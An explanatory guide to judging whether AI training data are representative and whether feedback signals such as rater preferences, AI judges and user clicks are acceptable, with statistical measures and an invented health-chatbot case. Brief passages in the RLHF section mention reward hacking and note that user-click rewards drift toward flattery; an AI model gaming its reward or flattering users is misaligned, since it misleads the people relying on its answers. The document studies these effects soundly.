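# How to judge whether AI training data are representative and the feedback signal is ethically acceptable

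## What is being judged: training data, feedback and objectives

Training data are the texts, images or other records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. Most chatbots also learn from a feedback signal, a judgment or measurement that marks some of their outputs as better than others during training. This signal can come from a person who compares two answers, the behaviour of users, another AI model or an automatic check. The training objective is the quantity that developers design training to increase or reduce, such as the accuracy of a prediction or the score that an answer earns.

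Lawmakers and developers ask that training data be representative of a target population, meaning the people, situations or texts the data should stand for, and that the feedback be ethically acceptable. Neither demand has an obvious test. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) quoted the draft of the EU's AI Act as requiring data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and added that the practical meaning of this is "often unclear". In January 2026, NIST (2026), the US institute for measurement and standards, still listed training data practices among the topics that urgently need standards, along with methods and metrics for testing AI systems.

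### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pre-training, developers have it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous corpus of text, mostly from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

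The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do anything else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

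Part of that difference comes from fine-tuning on labelled examples, each of which pairs a prompt with a good answer. The model predicts tokens as before, but developers usually score it only on those in the answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. By late 2024, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them generated by other AI models. "The training data" therefore refers to at least two collections, a corpus too large for anyone to read and a much smaller set of answers that somebody chose or generated. The two can differ completely in their mix of languages, topics and authors, so an assessor has to establish which one a claim of representativeness refers to.

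Developers call everything after pre-training "post-training". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in the abilities of general-purpose AI increasingly come from post-training, though larger pre-training runs still help. An assessor who examined only the pre-training corpus would therefore miss much of what shapes a model's abilities.

### How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

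It is usually much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this difference.

Suppose someone asks a health chatbot whether it is safe to take another dose of a painkiller two hours after the last one. The model, already fine-tuned, produces two answers. Answer *a* asks which painkiller it was and points to the minimum interval on the packet; answer *b* says that another dose is probably fine. A rater, a person whose judgments of model outputs serve as feedback, picks one. The record of that choice is an item of preference data. Some developers also ask raters how strong their preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced each rating to a choice of one answer over the other before training on it.

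Once they have many thousands of choices, the developers train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, altered so that it reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number, the score *r*, in place of text. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The formula above comes from giving each answer a positive "strength" and setting its chance of winning to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(a)) puts this ratio in the form above.

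If the reward model gives answer *a* a score of 1.7 and answer *b* a score of 0.6, the difference is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the formula gives a predicted probability of 1/1.33, or about 0.75, that a rater will choose *a*. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. It is about 0.29 if the rater chose *a* and about 1.39 if the rater chose *b*, in which case the parameters change more.

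Only the difference between scores matters in this formula. Scores of 11.7 and 10.6 give the same 0.75, so the scale has no fixed zero and no score that means "good enough". Raters' choices don't set such a threshold either, because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, and both may be wrong. A rater who faces two dangerous replies about painkillers still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The formula also assumes that a single score can capture what raters want and that their preferences are never circular. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out this restriction, which matters once raters with opposed views are pooled.

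In the last stage the raters drop out of the loop. The chatbot receives fresh prompts and writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT used choices on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 prompts for this stage. What the algorithm tries to make as large as possible is, in outline:

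average score of the answers − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Developers choose β. A large value keeps the chatbot close to the original model, while a small one leaves it freer to raise its score, including with outputs that the reward model rates highly but people do not like (reward hacking). So even in the simplest version of RLHF, the training objective includes a model trained to imitate some people's choices and a number that developers set by hand.

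Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. By 2026 the leading models go through many rounds of post-training, and several developers train specialist models first and then merge their skills into one model. One product may therefore have a dozen feedback signals, each with its own source.

### When no rater makes the choice

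Lambert puts the cost of using human choices well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and many teams use an AI model to make the comparisons instead. He writes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) objected that an AI judge is limited by its own training data, and that its verdicts may vary between similar cases and need verification. Assessing AI feedback therefore includes asking whether the judge's training data were representative.

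Users' behaviour is another substitute. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to replies. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team built a dataset of a million replies, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would earn a heart. They then trained a chatbot on three reward models, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. In a live test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat in both versions, and helpfulness fell more at 0.3.

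This method is appealing because the feedback comes from the people who use the product, rather than from paid raters following a developer's guidelines. But very few users give it, and Han and colleagues found that the hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots in commercial use, advises against training directly on such signals because of the problems it reports. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, and to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. That team now uses its models of user behaviour only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The two groups had different products and partly different signals, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they made different decisions about how to use clicks.

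Automatic checks do not depend on anyone's opinion. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run a piece of code against tests, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as the prompt required. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has taken up a growing share of the computing power used for post-training. It has only limited use for health advice, because a program can verify that a reply includes the emergency number but not that it calms a worried parent without misleading them.

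### Four things that "standard" can mean

People who call for standards on data or feedback may be asking for quite different things. Lead in drinking water illustrates the differences.

A reporting template lists what to state. The water company's form, for example, has a line for lead. HZN's *Types of standards*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body, calls this a "standard on data to be provided". A measure specifies how to obtain the figure, for instance in micrograms per litre by a fixed laboratory method. The glossary's nearest entry is the "testing standard", which may also cover sampling and statistics. A pass mark is the value or condition that has to be met, here the legal limit for lead. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* mentions the accuracy threshold at which a medical device counts as safe to use. A checking procedure sets out who takes samples, from which taps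 and how often, and who reviews the results. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, uses "conformity assessment" for demonstrating that something meets the requirements set for it, whether by testing, inspection or certification.

Having one of these does not mean having the others. A carefully completed form can record an unsafe level of lead in drinking water, and a limit is of little use to an inspector without an agreed way to measure lead.

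For training data, templates, measures and checking procedures are easy to find. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* offers a template, an extended "data card" on which developers describe a dataset. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) found that "representative sample" was used with several meanings and proposed three measurable concepts to replace it, with mathematical measures where possible. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessors, includes a checking procedure. It requires an examination of how statistically representative the training data are of the field of use, or of why limited representativeness does no harm. Its example is a collision detector trained on far more near-collisions than occur in real traffic, because those are the moments that matter. The requirement is sensible, but it sets no numerical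 threshold for sufficient representativeness, so assessors must use their own judgment.

Criteria for judging feedback seem less developed than those for training data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the methods, leaves open how to decide when to use scarce human labels and when to rely on AI scores. Han and colleagues say that a user signal should be plentiful enough, correlate with long-term satisfaction, and be clearly positive or negative, but they set no thresholds and write that the selection often begins with "vibes". Outsiders can seldom check such decisions. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

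A handful of documents cannot settle the matter, but they suggest a hypothesis worth testing, which is that templates and measures exist for training data but thresholds for passing are rare, and that feedback has fewer of all three.

### An invented case

The following case and all its figures are invented. A developer is building a health-information chatbot for a country in which every adult speaks one of three languages, A, B or C. The developer fine-tunes an existing base model on 200,000 conversations about health.

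| Language | Share of adults | Share of conversations | Number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 94% | 188,000 |
| B | 15% | 5% | 10,000 |
| C | 5% | 1% | 2,000 |

The developer then shows raters pairs of answers, trains a reward model on their choices and tunes the chatbot with RLHF. The developer describes the data as representative and the feedback as ethically acceptable, and an assessor must decide whether to accept each description. She has the table but does not yet know who the raters were, which of the three languages they read, what instructions they were given, or whether anything besides their choices went into the reward.

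## Deciding whom or what the data should represent

To check whether data are representative, you need to know what they should represent and in which sense of the word. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers used the phrase "representative sample" and found six usages. Line Clemmensen and Rune Kjærsgaard applied that list to AI datasets in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, and most of the examples below come from that paper.

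- Bare assertion: the writer calls the data representative and gives no grounds. One team in 2021 claimed that its Wikipedia passages represent "all the possible temporal-sensitive information".
- Absence of selective forces: nothing in the collection favoured or excluded particular cases. The makers of a dataset of online comments kept every comment from their source, whatever its topic, to avoid introducing a bias.
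- Miniature: the sample has the same proportions as the population. A set of animal pictures has many images of common families and few of rare ones, as in the wild.
- Typical case: one item stands for a group. Researchers who needed names for a test chose the ten most common first names for each race and gender.
- Coverage: the sample includes every relevant kind of case, in whatever proportions. A mosquito dataset includes both wild and laboratory insects for this reason.
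- Reference to a sampling method: the word is a placeholder, and the writer goes on to explain how they drew the sample. A study of suicide attempts called its sample of US adults representative, then explained that it had oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults and weighted the results to restore national proportions.

The suicide study could equally count as a miniature because it was weighted, and writers often mix usages in this way. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended the last usage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard think describing the method is not enough, because readers can't judge it without knowing its aim. They ask dataset builders to name one of three measurable concepts first.

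Reflection means that the data match the proportions of the target population. In the invented case, 80% of the conversations would be in language A, 15% in B and 5% in C. Coverage means that the data include enough of every relevant kind of case, whatever its share. For example, users may rarely ask about poisoning, but a health chatbot's data should include many such questions. Representatives are single items that stand for whole groups, as when a developer writes one example conversation for each common complaint. Synthetic data and samples free of selective forces can each serve reflection or coverage, depending on their purpose. An unsupported claim that the data are representative serves neither, because it gives an assessor nothing to measure.

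Reflection and coverage conflict when a dataset's size is fixed, because each added rare case displaces a common one. The next section gives the formulas and an experiment on census data. Dataset builders mostly claim coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read papers that introduced datasets at two 2021 conferences, 108 at NeurIPS (machine learning) and 32 at ICCV (computer vision). A paper could count under several usages.

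| Usage | NeurIPS 2021 | ICCV 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 61% | 84% |
| Selective forces, absent or present | 38% | 22% |
| Miniature | 14% | 31% |
| Typical case | 13% | 13% |
| Bare assertion | 9% | 6% |

Nearly all the papers described their sampling. Those that mentioned selective forces mostly did so to admit that their data were not representative. Coverage may lead partly because the documentation template that NeurIPS recommended gives "geographic coverage" as an example. The survey also recorded only what authors claimed, and authors can claim diversity without having decided whose diversity matters. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) examined 32 papers from the corresponding NeurIPS track of 2022. A quarter made claims about diversity, but only three had explicitly considered groups of people when building their datasets.

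### Statistical and political representation

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces part of the confusion about the word "representative" to its history in both statistics and politics. A representative sample in statistics supports accurate conclusions about a population, while a political representative stands for other people and, on one theory, does so by resembling them. Resemblance is supposed to give those people a voice and a reason for trust, but it competes with other grounds for choosing a representative, such as expertise and accountability.

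American crop statistics came first from chosen representatives and later from a representative sample of farms. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgment to report on the local harvest, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. Because these reporters were chosen for their judgment, their own farms didn't have to be typical. That changed in the 1920s, when, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms. Probability sampling, in which every farm has a known chance of selection, eventually solved the problem of unrepresentative farms. But it ended the department's long relationship with its volunteers, and the government now used the figures mainly to plan its own interventions. Similarly, a developer could bring conversations in language C up to their exact share without giving speakers of C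 any say over the chatbot.

Judging resemblance also requires deciding which characteristics count. Anders Kiær, the Norwegian statistician who proposed representative sampling in the 1890s, compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents wherever they are tested. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every characteristic, let alone every combination of them. They cite a Jorge Luis Borges story in which the founders of a congress of the whole world cannot settle whether a Norwegian secretary would represent secretaries or Norwegian women.

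The choice of characteristics can exclude people. For *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study, Helen and Robert Lynd looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose Muncie, Indiana, partly for its small Black and foreign-born population, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They then excluded Black residents from their results, even from a table of schoolchildren's opinions on whether the white race was the best on earth. Newspapers and churches still treated the book as a portrait of America.

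### Of what, of whom and of when

Bergman and colleagues propose that anyone who calls a dataset representative should say what, whom and what time period it represents. They write about data for testing AI systems and warn that each stage of development needs its own analysis, so it is safer to apply their questions to training data than their answers.

One of their examples is a hate speech filter for Portuguese, intended for use worldwide. Portuguese is an official language in ten countries, but a random sample from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian. That matters because "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. They suppose that people in Portugal have ten times as many distinct hateful expressions as people in Brazil. The dataset might then need ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal as from Brazil, although far fewer people live in Portugal. The number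 of examples should depend on how varied people's expressions are, and population size is a poor guide to that. Giving extra weight to a few existing examples doesn't solve the problem, because it adds no new expressions.

Dates matter for a simpler reason. A set of Indonesian street signs from 1985 stops being representative once the country replaces its signs.

### Four possible targets

A developer who chooses current users as the target can count them, and data that match their questions prepare the model for the work it does. But if an early version serves some people badly, they may stop using it. Data from the remaining users will then make the neglect look like a lack of demand, which can perpetuate it.

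The case for including everyone affected is that the people harmed by a system's mistakes are often not its users. Bergman and colleagues give the example of software that screens X-rays. Doctors use it, but the images are of patients, who bear the consequences of an error. The people affected are harder to list than the users, and some may not want to be included. To appear in a dataset of faces, for instance, a person must let their face be recorded. A developer who respects a refusal will have a gap in the data and should disclose it or reconsider whether to build the system.

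For a product offered language by language, a natural choice is to represent all speakers of each language. Census figures are often available and include people who rarely go online. But speakers of one language may write about quite different things. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) compared the mix of cultural topics on web pages in the same language from different regions, using a distance that is zero when two mixes are identical. The distance was 0.079 between Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco, and 0.071 between English pages from India and the United States. Random halves of the pages from a single region were usually less than 0.002 apart. The team calls the analysis exploratory, and the topic labels are unreliable, matching the consensus of two human annotators in only 22% of the cases checked. However, the gap between regions remained when the team simulated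 labelling errors at the observed rate. Developers who want to represent all speakers of Arabic therefore probably need to divide them by region first.

The remaining option is for the data to represent a fairer distribution than the present one. One of Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's examples is a set of synthetic biographies that balances gender and nationality more evenly than the Wikipedia biographies it was based on, so that researchers could also test models on a more even population. This approach is appealing where the existing proportions result from past exclusion. But someone has to decide which proportions are fair, and they cannot work that out from census figures.

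### Faithful data about an unjust world

A model that learns from an accurate picture of an unjust society may help keep it unjust, which is the argument for training it on a fairer distribution instead.

Chasalow and Levy illustrate the problem with American life insurance. In the 1880s the major insurers charged Black applicants the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They justified this with data, including the 1870 census, that showed higher mortality among Black Americans a few years after slavery ended and while discrimination continued. Campaigners who won laws against the practice in several northern states argued that death rates could change, so figures from the time of slavery might not hold for free people. They also argued that equal treatment was a right, whatever the death rates were. More recent data could have answered the first argument but not the second.

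A defender of faithful data can reply that the injustice lay in how the insurers used the figures. People could have used the same table to demand better medical care, and altering it to show equal death rates would have hidden the need for that care. This is a good reply for health information. Suppose that speakers of C have more lung disease because their housing is damp. A chatbot trained on data without that difference would be less likely to suggest lung disease as a possible diagnosis to the people who have it.

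The reply is weaker for a model used to allocate money or opportunities, as the insurers' tables were, because an accurate prediction can continue the disadvantage. Even then, a developer can often leave the data unchanged and instead change the training objective or the rule for acting on predictions. The objection shows that accurate proportions are not enough to make a system fair, but it gives much less reason to falsify them.

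A model trained on faithful data can still produce unfaithful outputs, because training can introduce distortions that correcting the data would not fix by itself. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early image generator, with images from its training data. The generated Indian cars tended to look old and dilapidated, although the real images showed a wide variety. Across all countries and objects, the real images were on average 2.7 times as diverse as the generated ones.

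### Web corpora and the missing sampling frame

Survey statisticians draw samples from a sampling frame, a list of everyone or everything in the target population, such as a register of addresses. No such list exists for the texts a general-purpose model should learn from. Developers instead filter what automated crawlers have collected from the web, and nobody knows how likely a given text was to be included. The uses of these models are also open-ended, and Bergman and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to design anything close to a representative test for them. Auditors can still count the contents of a corpus and compare the counts with a stated target.

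Language is the easiest feature of training data to count, when developers disclose it. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) found only two multilingual models with a published language mix, both now several years old. English made up 89.7% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 78% for Google's PaLM. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix without relying on developers' figures, by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and measuring the languages of the output. It found a strong bias towards English. This method assumes that output mirrors training data, which the paper could check against published figures only for Llama 2.

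The share of each language in a public corpus can be counted directly, and it has little to do with the number of speakers. Common Crawl, the web archive behind many public corpora, was 46.3% English in 2021, with Russian next at 6.0%, according to figures in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025). In FineWeb-2, a newer corpus of languages other than English, the largest shares are 13.3% Russian, 12.7% Mandarin and 9.4% German, while Standard Arabic has 1.3%, according to *Apertus* (2025), a report on a set of open language models. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) notes that Tamil, with 86.7 million speakers, makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl and so counts as "low-resource", while Italian, with 66.8 million, counts as "high-resource".

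A corpus can also include a language but have very little variety in that language. *FineWeb2* (2025), the developers' own account of the corpus, counts 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. For most of its languages, the corpus probably has few documents in which, say, a parent describes a child's fever. The proportions a model learns from can also differ from those in the corpus. For 20 of the larger languages, for example, the Apertus team kept only the best 10% or 33% of the documents.

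Counting documents by region is much harder. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, using only the web address, and succeeded for 25.6%. Among these, the regions with the most documents had more than a hundred times as many as those with the fewest. A web address is weak evidence of where an author lives, and even the labels the team was most confident in matched the web server's location only 22% of the time.

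The same audit shows how much a judgment about coverage depends on the size of the groups used. The team divided the world into large regions and culture into 14 categories, and counted a combination of region and category as covered if it had at least 50 documents. All 266 combinations passed. When the team divided the documents by both language and country instead, almost a tenth of the combinations failed. Chichewa in Malawi, which had 546 documents in total, failed in every category. In 34% of the language-and-country groups, more than half the documents came from a single website.

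Basu and colleagues used captions to study where images come from. They selected pictures of 20 common things, such as houses, flags and beaches, from three large English-language collections and had a language model identify the country wherever a caption gave a clue to it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the located images, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. How often a country appeared correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). In Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so collecting in other languages changes the geographic distribution considerably. More than half the English captions gave no location. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of five image collections, adds that the places mentioned in captions need not be where the photograph or the photographer came from.

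Basu's team then compared the largest collection with the real world, which most audits do not attempt. They counted a country as underrepresented if its share of, say, car pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of the world's cars. By this test, 47% of countries were underrepresented for cars, 56% for mountains and only 5% for islands. But 43% of countries were overrepresented for islands, with at least one and a half times their real share. The team checked eight categories in all, and none closely followed its real distribution across countries.

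Smaller, purpose-built datasets have similar gaps. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of datasets for language technology, links 36.4% of its country entries to the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany. It lists no explicitly attributed dataset for 39 of 197 countries. A developer who wants to fill a gap in a web corpus may therefore have to collect new material.

### The target for the health chatbot

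The developer in the invented case called the data representative without saying whom they represent. The claim is false if it refers to the country's adults, because speakers of C are 5% of adults but have 1% of the conversations. The developer would need 25,250 more conversations in B and 9,750 more in C to match the adult population while keeping every conversation in A. The claim might be true of present users, but perhaps only because the chatbot answers badly in B and C and people have stopped using it.

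The assessor decides that the data should represent everyone whose health may depend on the answers: adults who speak any of the three languages, and the children and relatives they ask about. She makes coverage the main criterion. Speakers of C fall ill in about as many ways as speakers of A, so a collection in C that matched their 5% share could still contain no conversations about a poisoned toddler. She keeps the adult proportions as a second check, since a large shortfall is a sign of neglect. She also specifies a date, because advice on medicines changes.

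Her decision applies only to the 200,000 conversations. The base model learned from a web corpus that the developer did not choose, and she asks separately for whatever its makers have published about the languages in it. Besides the table of languages, she now needs to know how many conversations in each language deal with each kind of health problem, how old the patients were and when the conversations took place.

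## Measuring how well a dataset represents its target

An assessor who has chosen a target can begin by subtracting each group's share of the target population from its share of the data. In the invented case, language A is 14 percentage points over, B is 10 points under and C is 4 points under. The total variation distance turns such differences into one number by adding them up without their signs and halving the sum:

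distance = ½ × (0.14 + 0.10 + 0.04) = 0.14

Halving is necessary because a surplus in one group is always a shortfall in another, so each misplaced item would otherwise count twice. A distance of 0 means the data and the target have identical proportions, and 1 means they have no group in common. At a distance of 0.14, the developer would have to replace 14% of the conversations, or 28,000, to match the adult population without enlarging the collection.

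Small groups hardly affect this distance. If the developer replaced every conversation in C with conversations in A, the distance would rise only from 0.14 to 0.15. The assessor therefore also divides each group's share of the collection by the share it would have in a matching one. The result is a third for B and a fifth for C, which makes the neglect of C much easier to see.

### Ages and other ordered quantities

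Ages and incomes have an order that languages lack, and a measure can use it. For every age, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic takes the share of patients of that age or younger, once in the data and once in the target, and reports the largest gap between the two:

D = largest value of |F_data(x) − F_target(x)| over all ages x

Suppose a tenth of the conversations in a dataset are about five-year-olds when they should be about four-year-olds, and the data otherwise match the target. D is then 0.10. D would still be 0.10 if those conversations were about 64-year-olds, although that mistake matters far more for medical advice.

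The Wasserstein distance tells the two mistakes apart. The usual picture is of two heaps of earth, where the distance is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. In its simplest version the formula is:

W = smallest possible average of |x − y|, over all ways of pairing the data (x) with the target (y)

For a single quantity such as age, W is the area between the two cumulative curves. Moving a tenth of the patients by one year gives W = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 years, and moving them by 60 years gives 6 years. W has the units of whatever it measures, so a distance in years cannot be compared with one in dollars.

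Assessors mostly apply these measures to one characteristic at a time. A collection can match the population on language and on age and still contain no children who speak C. Some versions cover several characteristics at once, but according to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, they require a lot of computation on large datasets with many characteristics.

### Variety within the data

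All the measures so far compare the data with a target, which suits reflection. Coverage calls for a measure of variety, and the best known is Shannon entropy. If s is a group's share of the data and ln is the natural logarithm,

H = −(sum of s × ln s over all groups)

Entropy is 0 when every item belongs to one group and highest when all groups are the same size. The developer's conversations have an entropy of 0.25, compared with 0.61 for the adult population and 1.10 for three equal groups. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the number of equally common languages that would be just as varied. That number is 1.3 for the conversations, 1.8 for the population and 3 for equal groups.

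Other collections that the developer might have built show how far the measures can disagree.

| Collection | Shares of A, B and C | Distance from adult population | Entropy | Conversations in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 94%, 5%, 1% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2,000 |
| Same size, matching adults | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0 | 0.61 | 10,000 |
| Only 2,000 conversations, matching adults | 80%, 15%, 5% | 0 | 0.61 | 100 |
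| Same size, equal languages | 33% each | 0.47 | 1.10 | about 66,700 |
| Same size, A and C exchanged | 5%, 15%, 80% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 160,000 |

The collection with A and C exchanged has the same entropy as the population because entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. Yet four-fifths of its conversations are in C, the language of one adult in twenty. The collection of 2,000 conversations matches the population on both measures, but it has only 100 conversations in C, too few to cover many illnesses. Neither measure accounts for the size of the dataset, so an assessor also needs the raw counts.

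Entropy also treats everything within a group as alike. Two thousand conversations in C about the same cold count for as much as two thousand about different illnesses. Geometric diversity avoids this by working on the items themselves, after a program has turned each into a list of numbers, or vector. For a set of items S whose vectors form the columns of a table D,

G(S) = √det(DᵀD)

Here det is the determinant, and G is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the vectors. With two items, the box is a parallelogram and G is its area. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and enclose an area of 1. The more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) encloses an area of 0.6, and two copies of the same vector enclose an area of 0.

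In this form the measure can only compare sets with the same number of items. It also falls to zero for any dataset with more items than there are numbers in each item's vector, which includes most large datasets, so analysts use a modified calculation for these. The vectors may also miss the differences an assessor cares about. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an experiment in which choosing geometrically varied pictures did not always improve the balance of men and women. They explain that this happens when pictures of the two groups have similar vectors.

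### Reflection and coverage on California census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tested how the two aims affect a model. They used records from a 2018 US census survey of people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and earned at least $100 in the past year. The records included 195,665 such people in California. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of each person's income from nine variables, including age, education, weekly hours, sex and race. In each of five rounds, they held back a fifth of the Californians for testing and drew samples of 31,306 from the rest.

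To keep the population's proportions in the miniature sample, the researchers divided people into 54 groups, by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, and drew at random from each group in proportion to its size. They built coverage samples in two ways. The density-based method gave a higher chance of selection to records that lay far from their nearest neighbours. The determinantal method favoured sets of records with high geometric diversity.

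| Sample | Mean squared error | Demographic disparity | Entropy of race | Wasserstein distance from population, weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 1.184 | 0.066 |
| Density-based coverage | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 1.820 | 3.709 |
| Determinantal coverage | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 1.939 | 1.151 |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. A model trained on all 156,532 available records had an error of 0.7912, so the miniature was almost as accurate with a fifth of the records. The density-based sample raised the error by about 5% but cut demographic disparity by about a third. The researchers measured disparity as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap between the distributions of predicted incomes for White and Native American workers. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californian records.

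If two groups really have different incomes, accurate predictions will differ too, so a model can reduce the disparity by predicting less accurately. The researchers also calculated a disparity that takes actual income into account, and it fell from 0.0017 with the miniature to 0.0010 with the density-based sample. This is better evidence of fairer treatment, though neither figure measures the size of the errors for Native American workers.

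The determinantal sample had the most varied racial mix and about seven times the geometric diversity of the density-based sample, but it reduced disparity much less. A developer who picked the sample with the highest diversity score would have missed the one with the least disparity.

The results changed when the researchers applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. The density-based sample gave lower errors than the miniature in 41 of the 50 places and performed 4% better on average. Models trained on Massachusetts data showed a similar pattern. A miniature suits the population it came from, but coverage gives some protection if that population changes or the developer has misjudged it. The experiment used a simple model and nine facts per person, so its percentages can't be applied to a chatbot.

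### Why small groups need their own counts

Proportions also matter in the test set, the examples that developers hold back to measure errors. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a draft by engineers from the French rail, aviation and car industries, required test data to contain operating conditions in the proportions expected in use, since otherwise the measured performance would be wrong. It allowed training data to contain far more of the difficult or critical situations, such as take-off and landing for an aircraft. The draft acknowledged that it is hard to determine how much data a given precision requires.

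For the precision of a test result, basic statistics provides an answer. If a model makes errors at a rate *e* on *n* randomly chosen items, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

Suppose the developer of the health chatbot tests it on 2,000 conversations in the same proportions as the training data, so that only 20 are in C. If the chatbot gets two of those 20 wrong, its error rate in C is 10%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. That range extends below zero because the formula is rough for so few items. An exact calculation gives a range from about 1% to 32%, so the chatbot could be excellent in C or wrong nearly a third of the time.

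Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 384 items. A test set in the data's proportions would need 38,400 conversations to include that many in C. Testing 384 in each language takes 1,152, fewer than the developer uses now. The assessor can then multiply the three error rates by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and add the results to get an estimate for the adult population, which follows the draft's rule about proportions. With error rates near 10%, this estimate would be less precise, with a margin of about 2.4 points, against 1.5 if she applied the same weights to the present test set.

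The number of conversations in each group shrinks quickly when an assessor combines language with other characteristics. Suppose she sorts the training conversations in each language into 40 kinds of health problem and four age bands, which makes 160 cells per language. The 188,000 conversations in A then average 1,175 per cell, and the 2,000 in C average 12.5. Recording the patient's sex as well halves these averages. Many cells in C will be empty, since people ask about colds more often than about poisoning.

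This happens because each new characteristic multiplies the number of cells while the number of items stays the same. The California miniature would include about 280 Native Americans, an average of 47 per cell when divided into three age bands and two sexes. Dividing them further by whether they have a degree, are married and were born in the US would leave about six per cell. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used only age, sex and race to avoid such small cells. An assessor therefore has to choose combinations, such as poisoning in young children, where a failure would do serious harm, and ask for new data on them in each language.

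### What more data from one group achieves

New data cost money, so it helps to know how far they would reduce errors. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error in a group *g*:

error in g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number across all groups. The first term shrinks only as the group's own data grow, while the middle term shrinks as data from any group grow. The last term, δ, is error that more data will not remove. The team estimated the constants by training models on many subsets of a dataset, varying in size and group mix, and fitting the formula to the results.

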